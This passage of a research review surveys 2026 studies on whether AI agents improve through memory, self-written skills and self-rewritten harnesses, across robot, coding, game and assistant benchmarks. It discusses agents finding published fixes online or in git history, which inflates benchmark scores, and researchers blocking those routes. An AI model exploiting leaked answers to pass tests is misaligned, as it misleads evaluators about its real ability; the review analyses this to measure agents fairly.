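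### Simulated robots

*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, November 2026) tested memory on simulated robot tasks. GPT-6-Astra looked through the robot's cameras and specified where its arms and grippers should go. It practised each task for up to 15 episodes and rewrote a page-limited set of notes after each one. The researchers then froze the notes and tested the agent on 510 scenes from EBench, a benchmark of 26 tasks that include inserting pegs and collecting bottles.

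Success rose from 46.7 percent without notes from practice to 81.7 percent with them. Both agents had a short plan drawn from a demonstration, so the difference comes from the notes and from variation between runs, which may be considerable. On 130 scenes covering all 26 tasks, a separate run without the notes scored 60.8 percent, compared with 81.5 percent with them. A gain of about 21 points may therefore be a safer estimate than 35. On RoboDojo, a second benchmark, the notes raised success from 40.8 to 66.1 percent on 126 matched episodes.

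These gains came from repeated rewriting, which did so much damage in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, but the two results are compatible. Each robot task had its own notes, which included commands from past attempts as evidence, and on EBench practice stopped after three successes in a row. Fifteen rewrites is also a short run, since the streamed ScienceWorld store in *Useful Memories* did not peak until around the 20th update. The robot experiment therefore shows that a few rounds of practice can help a great deal, but not whether the improvement lasts.

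The notes helped much less when GPT-6-Astra handed the movements to a separate trained controller. On 40 high-precision practice scenes, they raised successes from 6 to 19 when the model moved the robot itself, and from 9 to 10 when the controller did. Yao and colleagues suggest that lessons about movement help little if the model can only decide when to call the controller. Even with direct control, 8 of the 13 extra successes came from peg insertion, and nut fitting did not improve.

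None of these learning gains was measured on a physical robot. Both robot benchmarks pause the simulation while the model computes its next action, and end an episode automatically when the task is complete. A real robot would have to act while objects kept moving and recognise for itself when it had finished. Even in simulation, each episode uses millions of tokens.

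## Coding tasks: whether memory rescues more work than it spoils

Software repositories should suit an agent that learns from experience, because it returns to the same files, a project's conventions change slowly, and new bugs often resemble old ones. But an old fix can mislead the agent when similar-looking code needs a different change. Chen and colleagues released MemDev-Bench in October 2026 to measure both effects.

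They took 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, spread over 12 Python projects, and matched them with 2,987 earlier pull requests (proposed code changes) from the same projects. A language model graded how useful each pull request would be for the later task, and engineers checked the grades. About 40 percent were useful to some degree. The team then turned each pull request back into a task with runnable tests. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted these earlier tasks itself, so its memory came from its own work, including its mistakes, rather than from the developers' finished fixes.

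Each target task had three possible histories of earlier tasks. The relevant history contained 3 to 10 useful tasks. The noisy history mixed in unrelated ones, for a total of 7 to 21. The longest history, with 13 to 35 tasks, kept the useful ones and added recent work from elsewhere in the project. This history is the closest of the three to what an agent would accumulate in a real job.

### Answers that leak into the test

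The success rate of the agent without memory fell from 93 to 73 percent once it could no longer look up the published fixes online. That drop is about 70 of the 344 tasks, several times larger than any effect of memory in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

An agent with no access to search engines or code-hosting sites may still find the later fix in the repository's git history or in a newer copy of the project installed elsewhere on the machine. Chen and colleagues blocked both of these routes but let the agent install other packages it needed.

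The memory store can also leak answers. If it covers a task that developers finished after the target task, or one resolved by the same code change, an agent that draws on that memory is close to copying the solution. Chen and colleagues therefore used only pull requests that had closed before the target one opened, and human reviewers removed any that gave away its solution. The model may still have seen some of the fixes in training, which would raise its score without memory and leave less room for memory to improve it.

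### Rescued and harmed tasks

The team tested memory on the 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three runs without memory, and on 50 sampled from the 211 that it had solved at least twice. The baseline came from three fresh runs. For each type of memory, they froze the store and ran the agent three more times.

They tested raw trajectories, placed in full in the prompt, and five systems that store shorter notes: A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS, Supermemory and Claude-Mem. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, rescued and harmed in each group with the longest history.

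| Memory | Usually failed: solved | Rescued | Harmed | Usually solved: solved | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | – | – | 94.0 | – | – |
| Raw trajectories | 39.6 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 90.0 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| A-Mem | 41.6 | 13.2 | 6.9 | 93.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Mem0 | 41.1 | 11.9 | 6.1 | 91.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| MemOS | 35.3 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 94.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Supermemory | 39.3 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 91.3 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
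| Claude-Mem | 42.6 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 96.7 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Every type of memory except MemOS rescued more than it harmed on tasks the agent usually failed, but only Claude-Mem did so on tasks the agent usually solved. Unrelated history seems to have added harm without reducing the benefit. With the noisy history instead of the relevant one, the five systems' average rescue rate on usually failed tasks stayed near 12 percent, while their average harm rate rose from 7.1 to 8.0 percent on those tasks and from 2.5 to 3.7 percent on usually solved ones.

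The overall effect depends on both groups, and the second represents more tasks. If the 50 sampled tasks are typical of the 211, the five systems would raise success on all 344 tasks by an average of 2.3 points with the relevant history, 1.0 with the noisy one and 1.4 with the longest. With the longest history, Claude-Mem would raise success by about 4.5 points and raw trajectories would lower it by about 0.8. Memory therefore seems to rescue only slightly more work than it spoils. All the systems are compared with the same three baseline runs, so if those runs were slightly unlucky, every system would look better than it is.

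The rescue and harm rates also include many changes that memory did not cause. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) ran a small coding agent twice on the same 48 tasks without cross-episode memory, and 19 percent of the outcomes changed. Chen and colleagues' counts imply a similar amount of noise. Of the 133 usually failed tasks, 68 failed in all three fresh runs and roughly 32 succeeded in all three, which leaves about 33 with mixed results. Any two of those runs would therefore differ on about 22 tasks, 11 in each direction, so an identical agent would appear to rescue about 8 percent of the tasks and harm another 8 percent.

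Most of the harm rates in the left half of the table are no higher than that, while the rescue rates are somewhat higher, at 10 to 13 percent. This suggests a small benefit, but the rates alone are not enough to show that memory caused any of the failures.

### How agents misapply old fixes

The failed attempts provide better evidence of harm. Chen and colleagues looked at the 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three fresh runs without memory, and read the failed attempts at them in which the agent used one of the five memory systems. They attributed a failure to memory only if memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit, and found 115 such cases. Attempts at these tasks across all the systems, histories and repeats would total about 3,400, so memory visibly contributed to failure in roughly 3 percent of them.

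The cases fall into four overlapping patterns:

- The old fix relied on assumptions that don't hold for the new task.
- The agent applied the old fix to the wrong component or at the wrong stage of a process.
- The agent started from a suitable fix but changed more than the task needed.
- The agent kept following the old fix after tests or other evidence had contradicted it.

Applying a fix in the wrong place was the most common error with every history, often after the agent had found the right file. For example, an agent that once fixed a date bug by changing how a program reads dates might make the same change when the new bug is in how the program prints them. Mistaken assumptions were most common with the relevant history, perhaps because an old fix to closely related code looks safe to reuse.

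Memory helped at the same stage of the work. On the 68 tasks that the agent had failed in every fresh run, it edited 74 percent of the correct files without memory, and only 2 of 18 combinations of memory and history improved on this. But 13 of the 18 brought its edits closer to the right lines. Some of that improvement is probably chance, since the team chose these tasks for their poor baseline results. Still, memory seems to help or harm mainly by affecting what the agent changes once it has found the file.

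### Why raw trajectories save steps

With raw trajectories as memory, the agent took about 34 percent fewer steps than without memory, and 29 to 35 percent fewer than with the five note-based systems. About half of the reduction came between its first and last edits. It also searched for and read files less often.

Chen and colleagues think this is because a trajectory preserves the steps of solving a task in order, including the files the agent inspected, the edits that failed and the test results. A summary tends to keep the conclusion and drop these details, so the agent has to look for them again. The pattern of savings fits this explanation, but the team did not test it directly. For instance, they did not add these details to the summaries to see whether the savings changed.

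The shorter runs did not necessarily use fewer tokens. On tasks the agent usually failed, it processed an average of 32.9 million input tokens per task with the longest history, about five times as many as without memory, because the old trajectories stayed in its prompt throughout.

On tasks it usually solved, the agent with the longest history took 81 steps instead of 131, but its solve rate fell by 4 points. With only relevant history, it took 95 steps and did worse on just 0.7 percent of the tasks. Either the unrelated trajectories misled the agent, or they led it to skip checks it needed.

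### Finding the right experience

Even a useful memory can fail if the agent reads the wrong part of it. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 coding tasks, each related to an earlier task in a pool of 300. It solved 26 without memory and 34 when the researchers gave it a short summary of the right earlier attempt. When it had to choose from all the summaries, it found the right one for only 36 percent of the tasks and solved 22.

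These seem to be single runs. If outcomes vary about as much as they did in Renor's test, the eight-task gain is slightly less than two standard errors, and the four-task loss could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tested five models on a larger set of 376 tasks, and the right summary helped all five, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. The benefit therefore looks real but is probably smaller than the first result suggests.

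Leakage may account for part of it. For at least 113 of the 376 tasks, the same pull request resolved both the new issue and the earlier one, so an agent's stored attempt at the earlier issue could already describe the change the new issue needs.

In this test, raw trajectories had little effect. The agent solved 27 of the 99 tasks when Zhu and colleagues gave it the full trajectory of the right earlier attempt, and 26 when it could search all the trajectories. A trajectory averaged about 25,600 tokens, compared with about 217 for a summary, so the useful part may have been hard to find.

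Memory did worse in *VibeMemBench* (2026), although the design favoured it. The researchers kept only the 111 tasks for which a lesson from the same repository had raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate. They then gave those lessons to five other models. Four improved by 1.1 to 4.5 points and one did not change, but the gains were small enough to be chance.

The researchers also tested four existing memory systems with three of the models, letting each system build and search its own store. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the agent scored below its no-memory baseline, and the average change was a loss of 2.4 points. A passage of everyday sentences with no software content had a similar effect, lowering the same three models' scores by 0.7 to 3.4 points.

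Some of the chosen lessons probably did well in selection by chance, which makes their weak transfer less surprising. The researchers compared four runs with each candidate lesson against four without it, and took the best of several candidates.

It is harder to explain why Mem0 and A-Mem lowered scores here but raised them on the difficult tasks in MemDev-Bench. One likely reason is that they had more records to choose from here. In MemDev-Bench, Chen and colleagues gave each task its own small store, which always covered at least three useful earlier tasks. In *VibeMemBench*, each system had to pick a single record from the repository's whole available history before the agent had looked at the code.

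### Skills that the model writes for itself

Many coding harnesses now load skills from folders of instructions and scripts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such skills help on 87 tasks, 16 of them in software engineering. Human contributors supplied one set of skills, which had to cover a general class of problems without giving away an answer. The model wrote its own skills in a separate condition. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

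| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Curated skills raised scores by 18 to 25 points, while self-written skills lowered them by 8 to 12. Software engineering was one of the areas where curated skills helped least, with an average gain of 11.6 points across 18 combinations of harness and model.

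The model wrote its own skills before attempting the task. In one session, it read the task, inspected the files and wrote instructions, but the prompt told it not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with those instructions. The model therefore had no experience of success or failure to learn from when it wrote the skills, and could write down only what it already believed.

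Sometimes it was wrong. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, a self-written skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres and built in a conversion. The agent followed it without question and got an answer that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. (Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept that reading as well.)

But bad advice can't explain most of the loss with Codex and Gemini CLI. In 10 of the 12 attempts that the researchers audited with these two harnesses, the agent never opened the skills, so their contents could not have misled it. Writing the skills didn't use up the agent's working time either, because the model had written them in advance. The 11-point drops remain largely unexplained. *SkillsBench* is good evidence that self-written skills can't replace curated ones, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

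Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, found that self-written skills helped when the model wrote them after solving a task. They ran 75 of the *SkillsBench* tasks with GPT-5.5. In Codex, self-written skills raised the success rate by 2.7 points, whereas in Li and colleagues' test such skills had lowered it by 11.3 points with the same harness and model. In Claude Code, the gain was 1.8 points. The team's own agent, MUSE, also tests and repairs skills before storing them, and its success rate rose from 46.95 to 53.42 percent. With human-written skills, it reached 59.67 percent.

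But the agents were retrying tasks they had already solved. MUSE produced skills for 47 of the 75 tasks, and its success rate on those rose from 74.9 to 85.2 percent. The researchers counted the other 28 as failures, which barely lowered the overall score because MUSE had hardly ever solved them without skills. The skills therefore made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve but did not enable it to solve new ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that testing each skill on its source task may overstate the gain.

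Even there, one skill clearly hurt performance. It contained a calibration routine that had worked once for a heating controller, and success on that task fell from 80 to 20 percent over five runs.

MUSE's skills also worked in another harness, Hermes, where they raised success from 37.2 to 51.9 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for human-written skills. This shows the instructions were not specific to MUSE, but Hermes attempted the same tasks with the same underlying model. On a separate benchmark of 100 task instances, MUSE's success rate rose from 43 to 48 percent, but with one run per instance, that gain could easily be chance.

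### Agents that rewrite their own harness

An agent can also store what it learns in its harness. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, tested two methods, AHE and Meta-Harness, in which a model reads an agent's trajectories and rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and control code. The agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 82 percent of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the original harness. It reached 96 percent after nine rounds of AHE and 94 percent with Meta-Harness, which ran for five rounds.

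These gains are weak evidence of general improvement because the researchers measured them on the tasks used for adaptation. In each round, the agent ran the same 50 tasks, and its trajectories guided the next rewrite. The researchers then kept the best-scoring version. AHE's 14-point gain amounts to seven tasks and could include fixes that work only for those seven.

The 96 percent score may also depend partly on leaked answers. In one test, the researchers added a workflow to that harness that AHE later developed for a different kind of task. The workflow blocked network-related commands such as "curl" and "git", and success fell to 66 percent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of potentially useful outside resources, which on SWE-bench can include the published fix. Chen and colleagues' agent, which used the same family of model, solved 93 percent of its tasks when it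 could look answers up.

The researchers then adapted each method's best harness to SWT-Bench, where the agent writes a test that exposes a bug rather than fixing the bug. After five rounds, they retested the harnesses on the original 50 tasks. The AHE harness had fallen from 96 percent to zero, and the Meta-Harness one from 94 percent to about 2 percent.

The main cause was a check that the harness ran before the agent could submit its work. While adapting to test writing, the model had programmed this check to reject any change outside the test files. The rule suited test writing, but fixing a bug requires changing the source code, so the harness now rejected every correct solution. Across all the benchmark pairs tested, conflicts over checks and submission requirements accounted for 87.1 percent of the tasks that went from success to failure.

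Adding the check alone to the 96 percent harness cut its score to zero, which confirmed the effect, though the agent probably still knew how to fix the bugs. By contrast, adding new rules for managing time left the score at 96 percent but made the agent take 79 percent longer. An agent can ignore a lesson in a memory store if it doesn't fit the task, but it can't ignore a check that the harness enforces.

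Forgetting was milder when the second kind of task also involved changing source code. After the harnesses adapted to FeatureBench, where the tasks are to add new features, the success rate on the original bug fixes was about 68 percent with AHE and 32 percent with Meta-Harness.

The experiment may overstate how often a harness would fail so completely. SWT-Bench phrases all its requests the same way, and with that wording Meta-Harness learned to recognise them and require a test file only when one was wanted. Zhao and colleagues reworded the requests because a rule that depends on a stock phrase would not work elsewhere, and the harness then stopped making the distinction. The methods also judged each new version only on the current kind of task. Rerunning a few of the old bug fixes after each rewrite would have exposed the faulty check immediately.

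## Whether agents gain general skill or only facts about their setting

An agent that has fixed ten bugs in a project may do better on the eleventh because it knows where the project keeps its date functions, or because it has become better at debugging. Better debugging is a general skill that would help almost anywhere, whereas the location of the functions is a fact about one setting that won't help in another project. Either one raises the score on the next bug, so a rising learning curve doesn't show which the agent has gained.

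Familiar tasks make it even harder to judge what an agent has learned. If an agent improves its score in a simulated shop, it may have learned how that shop works, or its first attempts may have prompted it to use what the model already knew about shops. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Learn2Play Bench* by inventing 20 text games whose rules a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

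### Games with unfamiliar rules

Some rules defy common sense. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. The agent sees its goal and the available actions but has to infer the rules from what happens. Ten games are fixed and repeat the same situation in every episode. The other ten are re-shuffled, so the menu, guests or characters change each time but the rule stays the same.

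An agent plays most games for five episodes and the five hardest for ten. It repeats each series three times, starting from scratch. The researchers scale the scores so that 100 is a reference result, usually the best possible, and the five hardest games carry half the total weight. They measure improvement in two ways:

learning gain = average score in the last k episodes − average score in the first k episodes

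learning slope = slope of the best-fitting straight line through the scores, in points per episode

Here k is two in a five-episode game and three in a ten-episode game. An agent that scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 has a learning gain of 65 − 25 = 40 points and a learning slope of 13. Unlike the memory gain, the learning gain compares late episodes with early ones in the same run, so it could rise just because the later episodes were easier.

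Li and colleagues ran eleven models in OpenCode, a harness that lets the agent review earlier episodes, keep notes and run code. The table shows six of these models and some comparisons. The peak is the average of the best scores from each of the three series.

| Player | Learning gain | Learning slope | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | +23.0 | 5.22 | 61.0 | 80.1 |
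| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | +23.8 | 5.88 | 56.1 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | +21.3 | 5.13 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | +25.2 | 6.30 | 51.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | +17.1 | 4.24 | 50.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | +9.2 | 1.83 | 22.3 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | +27.1 | 6.59 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, nothing carried over | −5.1 | −1.08 | 36.6 | 53.4 |
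| Kimi K3, nothing carried over | +0.3 | 0.42 | 31.9 | 54.7 |
| Best student in each game | +21.6 | 7.33 | 53.5 | 84.3 |
| Average student | +10.4 | 2.72 | 31.2 | 43.6 |

All eleven models improved in OpenCode. Agents that carried nothing over had learning gains near or below zero, so the games as a whole did not get easier. Those agents ran in a simpler harness, so comparing them directly with the OpenCode agents would be unfair. But Li and colleagues also found that, within the simpler harness, adding a full record of earlier episodes to the prompt raised the average score by 16.1 points with Kimi K3, 11.6 with Opus 5 and 6.8 with GPT-5 Mini. These are substantial gains from memory on games whose rules the models probably couldn't have known in advance.

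The peak scores are less informative, because an agent with several attempts will sometimes score high by chance. With nothing carried over, Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 but peaked at 54.7.

### How the agents compare with people

The best human peak, 84.3, is higher than any agent's, but it combines the results of the top scorer in each game, chosen from 21 to 30 college students. An agent's figure is an average over three series, and taking the best of 20 series would raise it too.

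The average student peaked at 43.6, lower than 30 of the 31 agent configurations, including those with no memory of earlier episodes. This score may understate what people can do. Students could not use code, which agents used to work out hidden formulas, and some students seem to have stopped trying. In a game about predicting a machine's outputs, one of the two top students ran 40 tests in the first episode, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the fifth.

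In 2025, Wang and colleagues found a clearer human advantage in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* Eight students played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, and all finished with a higher cumulative score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best learner of the three models tested. The games are too different to compare directly, but it no longer seems safe to assume that people learn faster than agents over a few episodes.

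Li and colleagues suggest that the best players do well because they explore more. In the fixed games, the action sequences of the top three students had an average similarity of 0.54 from one episode to the next, compared with 0.66 for agents using Opus 5. After a drop in score, the students beat their own best score in the next episode 13 times out of 39, and the agents 52 times out of 238. The second difference could easily be chance. Some of the agents in this comparison also carried nothing over between episodes, so they could not have known what they had already tried.

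### Full records and written lessons

In the simpler harness, Li and colleagues compared the full record with four methods that process it first: Reflexion, ReasoningBank, Agent Workflow Memory and EvoTest. EvoTest rewrites the agent's guiding prompt and a program that tracks the state of the game after each episode.

With Kimi K3, the full record came first or tied for first on all four measures. Its learning gain was 16.9 points, compared with 14.8 for Reflexion, 8.3 for ReasoningBank and 1.8 for EvoTest. Its lead over Reflexion is well within the variation between runs, but its leads over ReasoningBank and EvoTest probably aren't.

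Li and colleagues propose that a raw record helps because it preserves the evidence an agent needs to correct a wrong conclusion. In a game about combining gems, an agent using EvoTest tried to fuse jade with opal and got slag. Its prompt later included a rule against fusing any second- or third-tier gems, which excluded combinations it had not tried. It scored 83 out of a possible 791 in each of its last three episodes. With the raw record, it could have seen that the rule was based on one failure. This explanation fits the results on repeated rewriting, where logs of past episodes also tended to work better than lessons. Li and colleagues caution that one case does not show that compression caused the overall difference.

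With Opus 5, EvoTest had the highest peak and average, ReasoningBank had the largest learning gain, and Reflexion had the steepest slope. The full record led on none of these four measures. The learning gains of ReasoningBank, Reflexion and the full record were all between 11.4 and 12.3 points, too close to rank.

One possible reason is that Opus 5 writes better lessons, and its results with Reflexion give this some support. The learning gain with Reflexion was only 4.8 points on fixed games, where an agent can reuse its exact moves, but 19.4 on re-shuffled games, where it needs the rule behind them. With the full record, the gains were 8.8 and 14.3 points. A good written rule may therefore be more useful than a list of old moves when the situation changes. But this explanation is tentative, because ReasoningBank did slightly better on fixed games, and with Kimi K3 the full record was a little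 ahead of Reflexion on both kinds.

OpenCode outperformed all of these methods with Kimi K3 and Opus 5, perhaps because the model could decide when to reread its notes or check a plan. But GPT-5 Mini did worse in OpenCode, where it peaked at 34.0, than in the simpler harness with nothing carried over, where it peaked at 48.7.

### When the situation changes but the rule does not

The re-shuffled games come closer to testing general knowledge. Li and colleagues also had agents play the same games for ten episodes with the situation held fixed, then compared the learning slopes with and without re-shuffling.

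Some models learned about half as fast when the situation changed. Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.90 to 2.23 points per episode, Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 4.49 to 2.34, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 3.72 to 1.78. Opus 5 slowed only from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max, tested on nine of the ten games, rose from 3.16 to 3.57. Slopes varied a lot between runs, so the small changes may be noise, but the large falls are less likely to be.

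Judging from the game logs, the agents that slowed often seem to have remembered what worked without working out why. The simplest example is GPT-5 Mini, which was not part of the slope comparison, in a game where the player chooses dishes for a king with hidden tastes. In three of its five episodes, it served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had rejected dishes in that position and the menu kept changing. Opus 5 compared the accepted and rejected dishes, inferred a condition involving five features, and repeatedly scored 100 on new menus.

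The office game shows how much a general rule can reduce the need for testing. In the tenth episode, three agents faced the same new bosses with a limit of 30 actions. Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk predict what that boss likes, so it often chose a good action without testing first, and it scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 tested several actions on each boss and scored 67.

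The harness can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol slowed sharply with a changing situation in OpenCode, but not in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. Its slope in Codex was 2.51 with a fixed situation and 2.71 with a changing one. However, the fixed slope was already low, so it had less room to fall.

An agent can know the rules of its setting and still plan badly. In *Haunted Inn*, the player must assign guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. For example, putting an actor next to a scholar haunts both their rooms, while putting a guest with a lantern in the room with the mirror haunts only that room. In one run, Opus 5 had written down both taboos but still gave each guest the first room that looked safe, which left no safe room for the last actor. In the next episode, it planned to hold rooms back for guests with few options.

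That change looks like the beginning of a general skill, because reserving scarce resources is useful in many settings. But the score rose only from 100 to 115, against a reference score of 200. The guest list had also changed, so the better plan may not have caused the increase.

Scores in this game are also poor evidence that an agent knows the rules. Kimi K3 reached the reference score in all three series with no memory carried over, and had an apparent learning gain of 50 points. The two other models tested without memory also had positive gains, which suggests that the later guest lists were easier.

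### Recalled facts and reused procedures

*Learn2Play Bench* does not separate the kinds of knowledge that an agent carries forward. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, did this for personal assistants, with 204 episodes in 26 scenarios. The scenarios fall into four groups:

- Memory: the agent has to recall a fact or preference, such as which people must not receive a meeting note.
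- Updating: the agent has to replace old information, such as a deadline that has moved from June 14 to June 16.
- Procedures: the agent has to repeat a workflow of several steps, such as grouping, checking and prioritising reports of the same computer fault.
- Information gathering: the answer is already in the store, and the agent has to think of looking there.

Each scenario has seven to nine episodes, each in a fresh session. Some early episodes give the agent something to learn, and later ones test whether the agent uses it without a reminder. The researchers run the test episodes twice with the same prompt, tools and grader, once with the store and once without. The difference between the two runs is a memory gain, although it is measured in graded scores rather than success rates.

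An agent might still improve for reasons other than learning, so each scenario includes control episodes. Some remove the earlier information to check whether the agent can answer from the prompt alone. Others add similar but irrelevant information, present outdated memories, or offer the wrong skill. Xue and colleagues count a gain as evidence of learning only if it is larger than these controls can explain.

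They also check whether the agent used its store as intended:

mechanism score = (w + r + u + h + (1 − p)) / 5

Here w measures whether the agent saved the right information, r whether it retrieved that information and answered correctly, and u whether it handled updates correctly. The fourth term, h, is performance on test episodes far from the original lesson relative to those close to it, and p is the share of saved entries that are irrelevant. With the same model, the harnesses Hermes and nanobot both gained 13 points overall, but Hermes had a mechanism score of 0.64 and nanobot 0.57. The score shows whether an agent's behaviour fits the expected route, but it can't prove that the stored entry caused the gain. Proving that would require deleting or changing the entry and rerunning the task.

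The table shows the gains for seven models in Hermes, in points out of 100.

| Model | Memory | Updating | Procedures | Information gathering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +37 | +34 | +19 | +7 | +24 |
| GLM-5.1 | +23 | +36 | +9 | +11 | +20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +32 | +29 | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +26 | +28 | +14 | +6 | +19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +33 | +27 | +3 | +5 | +17 |
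| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +33 | +18 | +12 | +6 | +17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +26 | +12 | +5 | +9 | +13 |

Recalled and updated facts account for about three-quarters of the overall gain. Procedures added about 10 points on average, a third as much as recalled facts. Without the store, the models averaged 47 on memory scenarios and 48 on procedures, so the difference can't be explained by procedures having less room for improvement.

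Gains from procedures were small partly because an agent still has to carry out a retrieved procedure correctly, whereas a retrieved date can supply a missing answer directly. Xue and colleagues also found that the Hermes harness often completed a workflow but left it in the session's transcript, so later sessions had no skill to open. A better harness might therefore raise these gains, although the researchers' own attempt, Hermes+, did not. With MiniMax-M2.7, it doubled the gain from updating to 24 points, but the gain from procedures fell from +5 to −2.

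The exact figures depend on artificial scenarios, all generated by two coding agents, and on a language model's grading of open-ended answers. The model's scores were within 0.25 of the average human score, on a scale from 0 to 1, only 69 percent of the time. But memory beat procedures with all seven models, usually by a wide margin, so the broad pattern is probably sound.

### Evidence of transfer to new tasks

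The two benchmarks suggest that agents carry facts forward well but multi-step procedures less reliably, and that stronger models can also apply rules to new situations. Even these rules are narrow, since a king's taste in food is a fact about one imaginary court. Li and colleagues did not test whether playing 19 of the games helps an agent learn the twentieth faster, and Xue and colleagues also kept their scenarios separate.

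Both benchmarks are also short, with five or ten episodes per game in one and at most nine per scenario in the other. The ScienceWorld memory store in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* took longer than that to peak, so these tests could easily miss a plateau or a late decline.

*EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer to new tasks more directly. Its 267 test tasks, in web research, algorithms, software engineering and office work, each share a procedure with at least one training task. Skills that the researchers prepared from the training tasks raised scores in all 24 combinations of model, harness and type of work, by 6 to 10 points on average depending on the model. The researchers had extracted these skills from the work of other models, so the procedures could help models other than the one that first used them.

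Three automatic methods did worse than the prepared skills. ReasoningBank's average gain was between 0.4 and 3.6 points, depending on the model, and each of the three methods lowered scores in at least four of the 24 combinations. The prepared skills had an unfair advantage because the researchers used information about each test task to pick the right skill. Still, the result suggests that experience often contains a procedure that would transfer, and that agents fail to extract it or to find it again.

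Skills can fail to generalize when they turn a detail of one task into a rule for all tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested six ways of writing skills on six benchmarks. Of the resulting skills, 21 raised scores on the training tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, five of these kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. In one case, the original instruction was to create a summary file when a task required one, and the model changed it to always create one. The score rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 on the new ones.

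Some shrinkage is expected, because luck usually accounts for part of a skill's high score in training. Each benchmark also has only 17 to 40 test tasks, so a single task can move a score by several points. Piao and colleagues also tried storing only general guidance on how to write a skill. The model used this guidance to write a new skill for each task, then discarded the skill. This method scored highest on all six benchmarks, but it also let the agent check its work and retry once, which the other methods did not.

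Smaller pieces of experience seem to transfer better, perhaps because they recur in more tasks. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, found that agents mostly performed worse with skills covering a whole task than with no memory, but better on average with skills covering one subtask. Transfer also depends on whether new tasks call for what the agent learned. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports gains of 9 to 17 points on 86 unseen tasks from a memory built on 16 training tasks, but only where the new tasks produced the kind of failure that the memory corrected.

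The most direct evidence of general skill comes from *From Memory to Skills* (2026), where agents started work in a new domain with memory and skills from a different one, then continued to learn. In all six pairs of domains tested, they scored 2.6 to 5.1 points higher than agents that had learned only in the new domain. The consistency suggests that something general carried over, but the benefit was small.

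## What makes long runs fail: stored errors, lost detail or sheer size

Some agents get worse over a long run of tasks while others stay level. In Song and colleagues' coding experiment, ReasoningBank ended up hurting performance, while the team's own system still improved it. The three main explanations are that an agent copies its own past mistakes, that its store loses or buries a detail a later task needs, or that the store grows too large for the model to read.

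Stored errors, lost detail and sheer size are hard to separate as causes of failure in an ordinary run, because the agent's memory store picks up errors, loses detail and grows at the same time. The most useful studies hold some of these fixed, and they suggest that copied errors and lost detail can each cause a gradual decline, while the clearest failure from size alone was sudden and easy to predict.

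### Copying past answers

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. If the harness then stores the new output too, the agent has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task.

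They tested three agents that used GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies types of attack in network traffic. Each started with 100 to 180 example records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows the success rate in percent under four rules for what the harness stored.

| What the harness stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
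|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every answer | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Answers that a model judged to be good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Answers that passed a check against the truth | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every answer was worse than storing nothing new on two of the three tasks and made no real difference on the third. Storing only answers that passed the check raised success by 22, 10 and 3 points. The model judge helped a lot with health records but did slightly worse than a fixed store on driving.

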